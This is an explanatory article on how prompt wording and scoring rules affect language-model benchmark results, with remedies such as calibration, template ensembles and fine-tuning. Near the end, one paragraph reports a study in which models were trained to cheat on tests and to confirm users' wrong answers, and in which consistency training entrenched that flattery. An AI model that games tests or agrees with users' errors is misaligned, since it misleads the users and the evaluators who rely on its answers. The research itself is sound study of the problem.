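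They scored the outputs with the customary rules and then with Gemini 2.0 Flash as a judge. The judge saw the question, the correct answer and the model's output, and decided whether the two answers matched. On ARC-Challenge, the school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates under the customary rule, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. (The paper gives the remaining range as 17 points, which is impossible for 12 scores with so small a standard deviation. It is probably a slip for 1.7.)

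They also checked whether the templates ranked the models in the same order. For two templates and *K* models, Spearman's rank correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_k d_k^2}{K(K^2 - 1)}$$

where *d*ₖ is the difference between model *k*'s two ranks. It is 1 if the rankings are identical. With four models, swapping two neighbours gives 0.8. On ARC-Challenge, the average over all pairs of templates rose from 0.31 to 0.92 for the four open models. (The paper's table has 0.30 for the lower figure.) With the judge, then, most pairs of templates gave the same ranking or differed by a single swap.

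A different judge, GPT-4o-mini, gave almost the same results on ARC-Challenge. Three students also marked 3,600 answers by hand, and the judge's verdicts closely matched their majority verdict on every benchmark except NarrativeQA, which contains questions about stories. The students also agreed less with one another on NarrativeQA.

### How far the argument holds

Rigid text matching played no part in the ARC-Challenge result, although people often cite it as the paper's explanation. The customary scoring rule on all three multiple-choice benchmarks compared the probabilities of the options. Five of the 12 templates ask for a set phrase before the choice, such as "I have chosen option". With those templates, a comparison at the start of the reply would come before the position where the option belongs, which may explain part of the instability.

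Text matching can also work well or badly on the other benchmarks. The table gives the average rank correlation under both kinds of scoring, using the same models throughout.

| Benchmark | Customary rule | Correlation | Correlation with judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Probabilities | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | Probabilities | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | Probabilities | 0.15 | 0.50 |
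| NarrativeQA | Shared words | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | Careful text matching | 0.96 | 0.96 |

On NarrativeQA, "Fifty years" gets half marks if the reference answer is "50 years". On MATH, the software extracts the final answer and uses algebra to check whether it equals the reference answer. This gave results as stable as the judge's.

ARC-Challenge shows the largest improvement. Even with the judge, the ranking of the four open models on GPQA Diamond depended heavily on the template. The paper's main figure for that benchmark is 0.90, but it covers all seven models, and a group that includes much stronger models is easier to rank consistently.

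In FormatSpread, text matching made the effect of prompt format larger but didn't create it. For the open models, Sclar and colleagues compared answer probabilities in their main results and still found a median spread of 7.5 points. When they matched the start of the output instead, the median rose to between 12 and 28 points, depending on the model, and the share of single format changes that moved accuracy by at least 5 points rose from 11% to 24%. Much of the increase probably came from outputs that contained no permitted answer. For the Falcon models, accuracy had a correlation of more than 0.93 with the share of outputs that matched any permitted answer, right or wrong.

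The prompts Sclar and colleagues gave LLaMA-2 contained one or five examples in which the answer came right after its label, so a model that simply continues the text would normally put its own answer there too. The probabilities at that point are then a fair measure of what it would answer, and the spread mostly reflects real changes in its answers. Hua and colleagues could reply that comparing probabilities is also a faulty rule, but that objection is stronger for chat models than for LLaMA-2 used this way.

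The age of the models can't fully explain the different findings. Hua and colleagues also tested the chat version of Llama-2-7B, and its standard deviation fell from 14.1 points to 1.8 when the judge scored the answers. Training for chat and the lack of examples in most of their prompts may matter more. FormatSpread's results for GPT-3.5 are harder to interpret, because Sclar and colleagues couldn't get the model's full probabilities and had to score its answers by matching text. Some of GPT-3.5's spread may therefore come from faulty scoring.

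The strongest evidence for real changes in the answers comes from the students' marks. For each benchmark, they marked one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates. On 73% of the questions, the answers were either all right or all wrong. On the other 27%, at least one template changed whether the answer was right. The share that changed was 14% on ARC-Challenge and 48% on GPQA Diamond. Hua and colleagues present the 73% as proof of stability, and for average scores it is reassuring. But a change on more than a quarter of the questions is not a scoring artifact. (On MATH they changed the examples along with the template, so its 32% isn't due to wording alone.)

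### A judge also has a prompt

*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested 25 judges on 880 items, each under two instructions with the same meaning. In one pair, the instructions begin "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?", and both ask for YES or NO.

A judge can also disagree with itself when the prompt stays exactly the same. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore repeated each prompt and computed

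$$\Delta = \text{agreement between wordings} - \text{agreement between repetitions}$$

In rating the coherence of summaries, Claude Haiku gave the same verdict 99.8% of the time when the prompt was repeated and 79.2% of the time when it was reworded, a difference (Δ) of −20.6 points. The table shows the averages across judges.

| Task | Possible verdicts | Average Δ in points |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence of a summary | 1 to 5 | −18.1 |
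| Factual accuracy | Yes or no | −5.7 |
| Which answer people prefer | A or B | −4.5 |
| Which passage is more relevant | A or B | −3.4 |

The averages leave out judges that often gave different answers to identical prompts. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash was run through one provider, its repeated coherence ratings matched only 63.0% of the time. Its Δ was close to zero only because its agreement on identical prompts was already so low.

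Only the first two effects were clearly larger than 2 points, the smallest difference that Bellibatlu and colleagues consider meaningful. The test for this treats models from the same company as related, because they may share weaknesses. Much of the coherence effect comes from the five-point scale, since Δ shrank to −7.4 points when the researchers reduced the ratings to high and low. No independent person or model checked that the paired instructions mean the same thing, so some of the differences may be legitimate. These figures come from a rebuilt benchmark. The researchers withdrew the first version, in which the correct candidate always came first.

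*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) reports a larger effect. Two OpenAI models judged pairs of answers, and rewording the judge's prompt changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases. But the 20 cases are only 10 questions, each judged by both models, so the true rate could plausibly be about 10% to 50%. One of the two prompts also added step-by-step instructions. The answers were close in quality, so even the majority of 20 repeated verdicts could change by chance. Without rewording, 13.6% of single verdicts differed from the majority, but some of these differences may be due to the order of the two answers, which Yagubyan also randomized.

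Neither study undermines the main result of *Flaw or Artifact?*. Hua and colleagues used the same judging prompt for all 12 templates of a benchmark, so its wording could raise or lower all the scores but would do little to create or hide differences between templates. Their judge was also given the correct answer, and deciding whether "C" matches "option C" is much easier than rating a summary from 1 to 5. A judge is reliable for scoring when it has a reference answer, but less so when it has to assess quality on its own.

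### Separating scoring faults from changed answers

To tell whether a new template changed the model's answers or only their format, the builder has to save the outputs and read the ones whose marks changed. Suppose the ticket classifier gets 126 of 140 tickets right with one template and 105 with another. If 18 of the newly wrong outputs are sentences like "This is a billing issue" that name the correct category, the fault is in the scoring, and a looser rule would mark them correct. If the other three name a different category than before, the model's answers to those tickets have changed.

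For recent chat models, differences of tens of points between prompt templates on multiple-choice questions are mostly due to scoring errors. The real changes in average accuracy are smaller, partly because some answers become right while others become wrong. When the judge scored Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, accuracy barely changed across templates, but the model's answers to 7 of the 50 hand-marked questions changed under at least one template.

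The three biases also produce real changes, since the model would give the customer's ticket a different category. Unlike most changed answers, calibration can partly correct these afterward, because the probabilities still contain the information that the bias obscures. Calibration can't help with a ticket that is ambiguous to the model.

A prompt with three permitted answers doesn't need a judge. The software can ignore spaces, punctuation and capitalization, accept any output that names exactly one of the answers, and count all other outputs separately as invalid. A rise in invalid outputs suggests a problem with the answer format, which the builder can usually fix by changing the instruction.

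## Measuring how far a result depends on the prompt

Suppose the scoring rule works and the ticket classifier gets 90% of its 140 test tickets right. Someone else using the same model and tickets would have written a slightly different prompt and got a slightly different score. To find out how much the score varies, the builder has to run several prompts that a sensible person might have written.

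### Which prompts to compare

The prompts should differ only in the choices open to the builder: surface format, wording, placement, and the examples and their order. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, requires all variants to share the task, the inserted text, the answer format, the amount of reasoning and the scoring. Four such variants scored between 83.9% and 85.3% on MMLU questions, and the prompt accounted for 2.7% of the variance of the average score. A fifth variant left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so many responses were cut off. Counting the cut-off responses as wrong would have raised the prompt's share to 70%.

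Deciding which variants belong in the set takes judgement, and *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on ratings by language models, calls it a substantive decision rather than a technical one. For example, a support desk may want to test how typos affect its classifier, since customers make them, but that test doesn't show how much the builder's choice of template matters.

Four formats, four wordings, two placements, five sets of examples and three orders make 480 prompts. The builder can draw ten of these at random, so that each option comes up about equally often. This is better than changing one feature at a time from a favourite prompt, because it tests each option with different choices of the other features.

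A language model can write the alternative wordings. Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, had GPT-3.5 paraphrase the instructions of two benchmarks, and a person judged 90% of the paraphrases correct for one and 84% for the other. Leaving the faulty ones in hardly changed how models ranked, but each task had about 200 paraphrases, so a builder with only ten prompts should still read them all.

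### What to compute

| Measure | What it describes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | The score under a typical prompt | Hides all variation |
| Standard deviation | How far scores usually lie from the mean | Hides changes that cancel out |
| Spread | The best score minus the worst | Grows with the number of prompts |
| Worst score | What an unlucky builder would get | Falls with the number of prompts |
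| Share of prediction flips | How often the answer to one test input changes | Doesn't show whether the change is an improvement |

The spread between the best and worst scores tends to grow as more prompts are tested, which makes published spreads hard to compare when studies use different numbers of prompts. If scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points, the expected spread is 4.7 points with 5 prompts and 10 points with 100.

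The first four measures use only the total score of each prompt, and so can miss a great deal. Take two templates and four questions:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template A | right | right | wrong | wrong | 50% |
| Template B | wrong | wrong | right | right | 50% |

The spread is zero, and so is the standard deviation, but correctness changes on every question.

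Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProSA*, measure this directly. For each question they take every pair of prompts and compute the share of pairs in which one prompt gives a right answer and the other a wrong one. If *c* of *m* prompts give the right answer, this is

$$S = \frac{c\,(m - c)}{m(m-1)/2}$$

If 11 of 12 prompts give the right answer, *S* is 11/66, or 0.17. If nine do, it is 0.41. The PromptSensiScore is the average of *S* over all questions, and it is 1 for the two templates above. Zhuo and colleagues generally call a model robust if its score is below 0.1. Other papers count a question as changed if any prompt changes the result, as *Flaw or Artifact?* does in reporting 27% for its hand-marked questions. This method gives a higher figure, which also grows with the number of prompts.

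Accuracy-based measures miss changes from one wrong answer to another, as *POSIX* (2024) argues. A model that gives a new wrong answer under every prompt looks as steady as one that always repeats the same mistake. *What Did I Do Wrong?* (2024) instead defines sensitivity by how much the predictions vary. Comparing predictions doesn't require knowing the correct answers, so the builder can do it on unsorted tickets too.

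A model that always fails has perfectly stable results. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis by Frederic Sadrieh, therefore reports variability only for questions that the model answers correctly under at least one template.

### Splitting the variance

A more complete analysis divides the variation in the marks among its sources. Let *y* be 1 if the model gets test input *i* right under template *t*, and 0 otherwise. Then

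$$y_{it} = \mu + a_i + b_t + c_{it}$$

where μ is the overall average, *a* is how much easier the input is than average, and *b* is how much better the template is than average. The remainder *c* is the interaction, meaning that a template suits some inputs and not others. If every template runs on every input, the variances add up:

$$\mathrm{Var}(y) = \mathrm{Var}(a) + \mathrm{Var}(b) + \mathrm{Var}(c)$$

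In the example with four questions, every question and every template averages 0.5, so *a* and *b* are zero and the interaction accounts for all of the variance. If template A instead led to correct answers on the first three questions and template B on the first two, the questions would account for 73% of the variance, the templates for 7% and the interaction for 20%.

With one run per cell, the interaction also includes chance differences between runs. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls these prediction noise and measures them by drawing new answers to the same question with different random seeds.

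Sadrieh's thesis estimates the role of interaction from gaps between best and worst scores. It takes the gap between the best and worst template for each test example and averages these gaps. It then compares the result with the gap between the best and worst template on the whole dataset:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{\text{gap on the whole dataset}}{\text{average gap per example}}$$

This figure is 0% if the same templates are best and worst for every example, and 100% for the four questions. Over 11 datasets and four models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights, the average was 54%. It exceeded 70% on ANLI, a test of logical inference, and on WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. It was 15% on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most likely continuation of a text, because a few templates did badly on nearly every example. From the smaller to the larger model, the figure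 fell from 65.6% to 40.5% for Qwen and from 56.8% to 53.4% for Llama.

Comparing the best and worst templates misses over half of the per-example variability in these tests. The 54% isn't a share of variance, however, because when answers are marked right or wrong, one wrong answer among 15 templates produces as large a gap as seven. The figure is also an average over versions of the models that Sadrieh fine-tuned in different ways, and it may differ for the models as originally released.

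*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reports shares of variance, with the template and interaction terms combined. The prompt accounted for about half of the variance for most of the open models and more than a quarter for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The study ran each prompt only once, so these shares include prediction noise.

On MMLU, Romanou and colleagues attribute more than half of the variance to the prompt, while Messing attributes 2.7% to it. Part of the difference comes from the prompt variants, since *Brittlebench* includes typos, split words and stray quotation marks. Another reason is that Romanou and colleagues analyse the variance of single answers, while Messing analyses the variance of the average score, where changes on individual questions mostly cancel out. The prompt can therefore affect a single answer a good deal while having very little effect on overall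 accuracy.

### What the large measurements found

Mizrahi and colleagues collected 6.5 million results from 20 models on 39 tasks, mostly simple word puzzles and reasoning problems. They checked whether the models ranked in the same order under different paraphrases of an instruction. They measured this with Kendall's *W*, which is 1 if all the rankings are identical and close to 0 if they have little in common. Of the 25 tasks with automatic paraphrases, only two had a *W* above 0.85. On the ten word puzzles, *W* was between 0.27 and 0.54.

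One puzzle asks for a word without a given letter. When the instruction changed from "excludes" to "lacks", one Flan-T5 model rose from 19% to 81% and a smaller one fell from 54% to 12%. The published scores for this puzzle are all consistent with a test set of 26 inputs, evidently one per letter, which gives a standard error of about 10 points for a score near 50%. The rise from 19% to 81%, or from 5 to 21 right answers, is far too large to be chance, but many smaller differences on this puzzle could be. The 16 models in the main test are old and have at most 15 billion weights.

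In a smaller test with four OpenAI models, the benchmark's original instruction beat the estimated average over the paraphrases in 72.5% of cases. A score from the official prompt may therefore overstate how well a model performs with an ordinary one.

Zhuo and colleagues ran 12 prompts on eight open models and four datasets. Llama 3 70B was the least sensitive to the prompt, but three Qwen1.5 models with 7 to 72 billion weights were about equally sensitive. A higher average score didn't always mean lower sensitivity either. On a set of programming problems, GPT-4o averaged 79.8% with a PromptSensiScore of 0.15, while Llama 3 70B averaged 70.8% with a score of 0.07, where a lower score means less sensitivity. Llama was more stable partly because it tended to fail hard problems under every prompt, while GPT-4o often solved them under some.

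Sensitivity was also related to confidence. On commonsense questions, one InternLM2 model gave its preferred option an average probability of 0.88 where its answers were most stable and 0.53 where least stable. This is consistent with flips happening mostly on close decisions, like the ticket with 0.47 on Billing and 0.45 on Technical.

In *DOVE*, Habba, Arviv and colleagues (2025) present the largest collection, with more than 250 million predictions. They took 7,800 multiple-choice questions and varied five things: the labels of the options (6 versions), the separator between them (7), their order (6), the phrasing of the instruction (13), and the number of examples (zero or five). That makes 6,552 prompts per question, which they ran on small open models from the Llama, Mistral and OLMo families.

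OLMo's accuracy on HellaSwag ranged from 1% to 99%. The order of the options probably explains much of this, because one of the six orders always puts the correct option first. A model that always picked the first option would score 100% with that order and 0% with an order that always put the correct option last. If order is the main cause, the range reflects a strong preference for one position, which is a fault, but it doesn't mean that changing the punctuation can move a model's accuracy from 1% to 99%. Averaged over everything else, the choice of phrasing changed Mistral's accuracy by 8 points.

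Habba and colleagues found that adding five examples consistently reduced the sensitivity, but accuracy still varied by more than 20 points across prompts on every dataset they plotted for this comparison. The examples made little difference on a test of social common sense and on legal questions. Zhuo and colleagues also found that examples reduced sensitivity, with the largest part of the reduction coming from the first example. In *Brittlebench*, however, stray characters at the start and end of the prompt did particular damage when the prompt included examples, with losses of up to 27%.

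*DOVE* also reports that picking the best setting for each dimension separately worked better than picking the best complete prompt observed so far. This is mostly because each setting is tested far more often than each complete prompt. For prompts without examples, there are 3,276 possibilities, so 3,276 random runs cover each complete prompt about once but each separator about 468 times. The best complete prompt became a reliable choice only after tens of millions of runs. Tuning dimensions separately assumes that their effects roughly add up, and Sclar and colleagues' experiments with successive format changes give some reason to doubt this. If Habba and colleagues also tuned the order of the answer options, part of the gain would be unavailable in practice, because putting the correct answer first requires knowing it.

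*Brittlebench* tests the most recent models. The table gives the loss in points under the most harmful variant of each type, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Model | Typos and spacing | Stray characters at the start and end | Added text, such as a persona | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
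| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Damaged words lowered every model's score. The other three types of change are closer to choices a builder makes. Claude Opus 4.5 lost little from them, while GPT-5 lost about 5 points from two of them.

### Estimating a hundred templates from two runs

Testing 100 templates on a whole benchmark costs 100 times as much as testing one. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, reduce this cost with a method called PromptEval, which borrows from the statistics of school examinations. Its basic version gives each template a quality θ and each question a difficulty β, and models the chance of a right answer as

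$$P(y_{it} = 1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_t - \beta_i)}}$$

A template with θ = 1.2 has a 90% chance on an easy question with β = −1 and a 55% chance on a hard one with β = 1. The method has four steps:

1. Run a small share of all pairs of template and question, chosen so that each template and each question comes up about equally often.
2. Find the values of θ and β that best fit the results.
3. Use the formula to predict the marks for the pairs that didn't run.
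4. Average the real and predicted marks for each template, which gives the distribution of scores.

With 200 runs and 100 templates, each template gets two questions. Its simple average could only be 0%, 50% or 100%, which would exaggerate the spread between templates. The statistical model avoids this by using results from other templates to estimate how difficult each question is. Better versions also use an embedding of the template, or features such as the number of colons, so that results from one template improve the estimates for similar ones.

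On MMLU, PromptEval accurately estimated the distribution of scores over 100 templates using only as many evaluations as two ordinary single-template runs. Estimating the median usually took only 200 evaluations per task, while estimating the extremes took more. Maia Polo and colleagues suggest reporting percentiles instead of the best and worst scores. The 5th percentile describes what a user with no skill in writing prompts might get, and the 95th what an expert might achieve. The gap between these percentiles doesn't keep growing as templates are added, unlike the gap between the best and worst scores.

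PromptEval's formula has no term for the interaction between template and question, so when a template suits particular questions, the effect is counted as chance. PromptEval can estimate each template's average score but doesn't show which answers are unstable.

Maia Polo and colleagues also ran all 100 templates in full on 15 open models. Within a single MMLU subject, most models had an average spread of around 10 points. Averaged over all 57 subjects, the spreads were much smaller, and Llama 3 70B ranked first with every template. Templates that do well on one subject often do badly on another, so the differences partly cancel. Each subject also has only about 250 questions on average, and that small sample alone produces some spread.

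### How a small test set inflates the spread

Ten equally good templates can get different scores by chance. If the model always gets 112 of the 140 test tickets right and has a 50% chance on each of the other 28, whichever template it uses, every template has a true accuracy of 90%. The number of those 28 it gets right has a standard deviation of √7, or 2.6 tickets, which is 1.9 points. The expected gap between the highest and lowest of the ten scores is therefore 5.8 points. With 1,400 tickets and the same share of uncertain ones, it would be 1.8 points. With a different 140 tickets for each template, it would be 7.8 points, so all templates should run on the same tickets.

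To remove this noise, the builder can subtract variances:

$$\text{true variance between templates} \approx \text{observed variance} - \frac{\text{interaction variance}}{N}$$

where *N* is the number of test inputs and the interaction includes prediction noise. If the ten scores have a standard deviation of 2.6 points and the noise has one of 1.9, the true standard deviation is about √(2.6² − 1.9²), or 1.8 points.

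Shuffling the marks can test whether the spread between templates is just chance. Software randomly reassigns each ticket's ten marks among the ten templates, then recomputes the spread. Repeating this a thousand times shows the builder what spreads arise when the template makes no difference. If the observed spread is larger than 95% of these, the templates probably cause at least some of it.

The same quantities show how precisely a test measures the average score over all templates of this kind. For *N* inputs and *V* templates, Messing's formula, simplified to a single model and one run per cell, is

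$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{average}) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{input}}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{template}}}{V} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{interaction}}}{N V}$$

In the invented ticket example, with a true standard deviation of 1.8 points between templates, this gives:

| Tickets | Templates | Runs | Standard error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 1 | 140 | 3.1 |
| 1,400 | 1 | 1,400 | 2.0 |
| 140 | 10 | 1,400 | 1.9 |
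| 1,400 | 10 | 14,000 | 0.8 |

Using ten templates reduces the error about as much as using ten times as many tickets, without anyone having to sort 1,260 more. Adding tickets doesn't reduce the part of the error that comes from the choice of template, so the error of a test with one template can never fall below 1.8 points. That part doesn't apply if the company only wants to know how well its own finished prompt works.

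Repeating identical runs is usually the least effective way to use a limited number of them. In Messing's MMLU experiment, running every question three times with one template produced 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of using the same number of runs first for more questions and then for more templates.

### A plan for the ticket classifier

1. Draw ten prompts from the 480, and read them to check that they all ask for the same thing in the same answer format.
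2. Run all ten on the same 140 tickets, and run one of them a second time. This takes 1,540 runs.
3. If one prompt produces most of the invalid outputs, correct it and run it again.
4. Compute the mean, the standard deviation, the worst score and the average share of flips between two prompts. The share of flips between the two identical runs shows how much of the last figure is prediction noise.
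5. Use shuffling to check whether the spread is larger than chance would produce.
6. Read the tickets whose category changes. Some will be ambiguous to people too, and the company may need a clearer rule for them.

A much smaller test can estimate the average over all 480 prompts. For the OpenAI models, Mizrahi and colleagues drew a random paraphrase for each test input, so one pass through the test set covered many paraphrases. They repeated this 20 times, but the builder can get an estimate from a single pass of 140 runs. With 280 runs, the builder can try two different random prompts on each ticket and also estimate how often the category changes between prompts.

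## Reducing the dependence

If ten sensible prompts for the ticket classifier give noticeably different results, the builder can either use the model differently, for example by combining its answers from several templates, or train it so that the template matters less. Training requires access to the model's weights or to a fine-tuning service.

### Averaging over several templates

A template ensemble puts the same test input into several templates and combines the results. Voronov, Wolf and Ryabinin (2024), in *Mind Your Format*, average the probability of each category over *N* templates and choose the category with the highest average:

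$$\hat{c} = \arg\max_{c} \frac{1}{N} \sum_{t=1}^{N} p_t(c)$$

Here *p*ₜ(*c*) is the probability that the model gives category *c* under template *t*.

The researchers tested the method on SST-2, the film-review task, with two examples in the prompt and templates drawn from 216 combinations of labels and separators. With a single template, Llama 2 70B averaged 83% accuracy with a standard deviation of 14 points. With five templates, it averaged 95% with a standard deviation of 1 point, but the model had to run five times for every review. Falcon 40B rose from 79% to 93%, and to 95% when the researchers also applied contextual calibration. Llama 2 13B rose only from 79% to 85%, and its standard deviation was still 9 points. For most models, accuracy peaked at four or five templates. Smaller ensembles were less reliable because a single bad template has more weight in them.

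### Averaging or voting

A simpler ensemble counts each template's predicted label as one vote. Voronov and colleagues tried this early on and found that it did poorly on tasks with many categories. Seleznyov and colleagues later found that it worked well on large models. The two methods fail in different situations, as these invented numbers illustrate for a ticket whose correct label is Technical. Each cell gives the probability of Billing, then of Technical.

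| Situation | Template 1 | Template 2 | Template 3 | Average | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two templates are nearly undecided | 0.48, 0.46 | 0.47, 0.45 | 0.20, 0.75 | Technical | Billing |
| One template is badly wrong | 0.42, 0.50 | 0.40, 0.52 | 0.95, 0.03 | Billing | Technical |

Voting across templates ignores how confident the model was, so two templates that slightly favor one answer outweigh a third that strongly favors another. Averaging the probabilities keeps this information, but a single template with extreme probabilities can determine the result.

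With many categories, five templates can easily produce five different answers, so no answer wins the vote. The probabilities would still show which category came second under most templates. Seleznyov and colleagues used tasks with two to four possible answers, where a majority is much easier to reach. Voting also works on models whose providers don't reveal probabilities. For the ticket classifier, which has three categories, voting is a reasonable choice.

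### Five remedies on the same tasks

*When Punctuation Matters*, the paper by Seleznyov and colleagues, is the most useful comparison of remedies because it tests them all under the same conditions. It covers 52 classification and multiple-choice tasks, with 1,000 test inputs each, and eight open models with 1 to 9 billion weights. The formats vary in much the same ways as FormatSpread's. Every prompt has the same two examples in the same order. The remedies are:

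- **Batch calibration**, which estimates the model's preference for each category from a batch of real inputs and subtracts it.
- **Template ensembles**, which average the probabilities over five formats.
- **Sensitivity-aware decoding**, which replaces 15% of the input's tokens at random, measures how much the prediction changes, and penalizes answers that change a lot.
- **Fine-tuning on varied formats**, using LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of additional ones.
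- **Fine-tuning with a consistency loss**, which also penalizes the model for giving different probabilities under two formats.

For a batch of *B* inputs, batch calibration gives category *c* the score

$$\log p(c \mid x) - \frac{1}{B} \sum_{i=1}^{B} \log p(c \mid x_i)$$

If Billing gets a high probability on most tickets, the method treats this as a bias of the prompt and makes Billing harder to choose.

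Batch calibration did best overall. It raised average accuracy on all eight models and significantly reduced the spread on six, with almost no extra computation. Template ensembles reduced the spread on four models but lowered accuracy. Fine-tuning on varied formats greatly raised accuracy, as expected since it learns from correct answers, but it reduced the spread on only one model and increased it on another. Adding the consistency loss to fine-tuning lowered accuracy and increased the spread.

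Seleznyov and colleagues traced the loss of accuracy to ensembles in which one format did badly. The studies also used different baselines, which could help explain why Voronov and colleagues found a 12-point gain for Llama 2 70B. Voronov and colleagues compared the ensemble with the mean over single templates, which a few terrible templates can pull down. If four templates in five scored 90% and the fifth 55%, the mean would be 83% and the standard deviation 14 points, the same as for Llama 2 70B. Seleznyov and colleagues used the median over formats, which would be 90% in this example and much harder to beat. An ensemble therefore protects against picking a terrible template, but it may not improve on a typical one.

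### When the data shift

Seleznyov and colleagues then changed the test sets so that 90% of the inputs belonged to one category. The table ranks four of the remedies and the plain prompt by classification performance, averaged over models and tasks, using a measure that accounts for the unequal category sizes. A rank of 1 is best.

| Method | Original test sets | 90% in one category |
|---|---|---|
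| Fine-tuning on varied formats | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Batch calibration | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| No remedy | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Template ensemble | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| Sensitivity-aware decoding | 4.3 | 4.0 |

Batch calibration did worse than the plain prompt because, like contextual calibration, it assumes that the categories are about equally common. A company whose tickets are mostly about billing should skip this correction or adjust it to the known share of each category.

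Fine-tuning kept its average rank here, but its high accuracy depended on training with the tested tasks. In another test, where the training data came from a general collection of instructions instead, accuracy fell below that of the plain prompt.

The scoring method also mattered. For Gemma 2 9B, the standard deviation across formats was 16 points when the model wrote its answer and only an exact match counted as correct, but 1.5 points when the software compared the probabilities of the permitted answers. Results for all eight models varied less across formats when scored by probabilities. Some of the difference is probably due to exact matching marking correct answers as wrong because of their form.

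### Larger models

Seleznyov and colleagues also tested two much larger models on 10 of the tasks. The average spread was 3.2 points for GPT-4.1 and 4.5 for DeepSeek V3, compared with 16.1 for Llama 3.1 8B and 19.0 for Qwen 2.5 7B. The larger models' scores still varied by 8 to 10 points on some tasks.

Majority voting cut the average spread to 1.8 points for GPT-4.1 and 2.8 for DeepSeek V3, and it reduced the spread in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and task. Average accuracy rose by only 0.1 points on each model. For a strong model, an ensemble makes results steadier but adds hardly any correct answers. It also costs several times as much, which is hard to justify unless individual decisions matter a great deal.

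Rewriting a prompt once takes less computation than running several versions of it. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) analysed 132,000 prompt variants and found that high-scoring prompts also gave less variable results. The stable prompts used precise technical terms and contained explicit instructions. An automatic rewriter based on these patterns reduced the variance in code generation by up to 40.7%. High-scoring prompts are more stable partly because a prompt that nearly always succeeds has little room to vary, but clear terms and explicit instructions are sensible anyway.

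### Training on many phrasings

Remedies applied when the model is used don't change the model, and the builder has to apply them again for each task. Training could in principle remove the problem in the model itself. The simplest way is to show the model each training case in several templates, always with the same correct answer.

Meng, Cao and Pottinger (2025), in *Robust LLM-based Column Type Annotation via Prompt Augmentation with LoRA Tuning*, trained FLAN-T5 Base, a small model, on the narrow task of naming the type of data in a table column. They trained it with either one prompt template or three, then tested it with two new templates, one of them deliberately rambling ("I mean if you want to"). After training on one template, the model's F1 score on web tables was 0.602 with that template and 0.359 with the rambling one. After training on three, the scores with the same two templates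 were 0.646 and 0.638.

The model also saw three times as many prompts in the second case. In a fairer comparison, where FLAN-UL2 saw the same number of prompts in both cases, the variation between templates fell from nearly 4 points to 2.3. The benefit was much larger when Meng and colleagues trained all the weights of Llama 3.1 8B. With a single training template, its score fell by an average of 58 points on the two new templates, and training on three templates recovered much of this loss.

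This result is more compatible with *When Punctuation Matters* than it first seems, because the two studies used different baselines. Meng and colleagues compared fine-tuning on varied templates with fine-tuning on one template, which can tie a model closely to that template. Seleznyov and colleagues compared it with a model that was not fine-tuned but was given two examples in the test format. Varying the templates mostly prevents the damage that fine-tuning on one template does. It therefore makes sense for anyone fine-tuning a ticket classifier, but fine-tuning only to make a model less sensitive to prompt format is harder to justify.

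### Consistency losses

Varied training asks for the right answer under each phrasing separately. A consistency loss also asks for similar probabilities under different phrasings. For two phrasings with probabilities *p* and *q*, the training minimizes

$$\text{CE}(p, y) + \text{CE}(q, y) + \beta\, \text{JS}(p, q)$$

CE is the usual penalty for giving the correct answer *y* a low probability, and β sets the weight of the new term. JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different.

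This penalty doesn't depend on whether the answer changes. The answer for the ticket about the paid upgrade flips when its probabilities change from (0.47, 0.45, 0.08) to (0.45, 0.47, 0.08), but the divergence is only about 0.0002. A change from (0.95, 0.03, 0.02) to (0.75, 0.20, 0.05) doesn't change the answer, yet its divergence is about 0.044, roughly 200 times as large. A consistency loss therefore penalizes flips only slightly in the doubtful cases, where most of them happen.

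Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025), in *Flip-Flop Consistency*, use the answers themselves, and their method needs no cases with known answers:

1. Run each training input under all the templates.
2. If more than half of them give the same answer, treat it as correct. Otherwise skip the input.
3. Train the model to give this answer under every template, and pull the uncertain or dissenting templates towards the confident ones.

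This method raised agreement between templates by 11.6 points and average F1 by 8.9 points across 11 datasets. Training on the majority answers alone, without the pull in step 3, raised F1 by 8.4 points. The benefits mostly carried over to other datasets, with higher agreement in 64 of 80 combinations of training and test set. But the method skips inputs without a majority answer, which include many of the least stable ones. And if most templates lead to the same mistake, it teaches the model to make that mistake every time.

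The same risk applies to behavior. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, trained 108 models to misbehave in various ways, then applied seven methods that reward a model for agreeing with itself. Most of these methods reduced cheating on tests more often than they increased it. But when a model had learned to confirm users' wrong answers, the training usually made this worse, and only 12% to 42% of runs reduced it, depending on the method.

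### When phrasings pull in different directions

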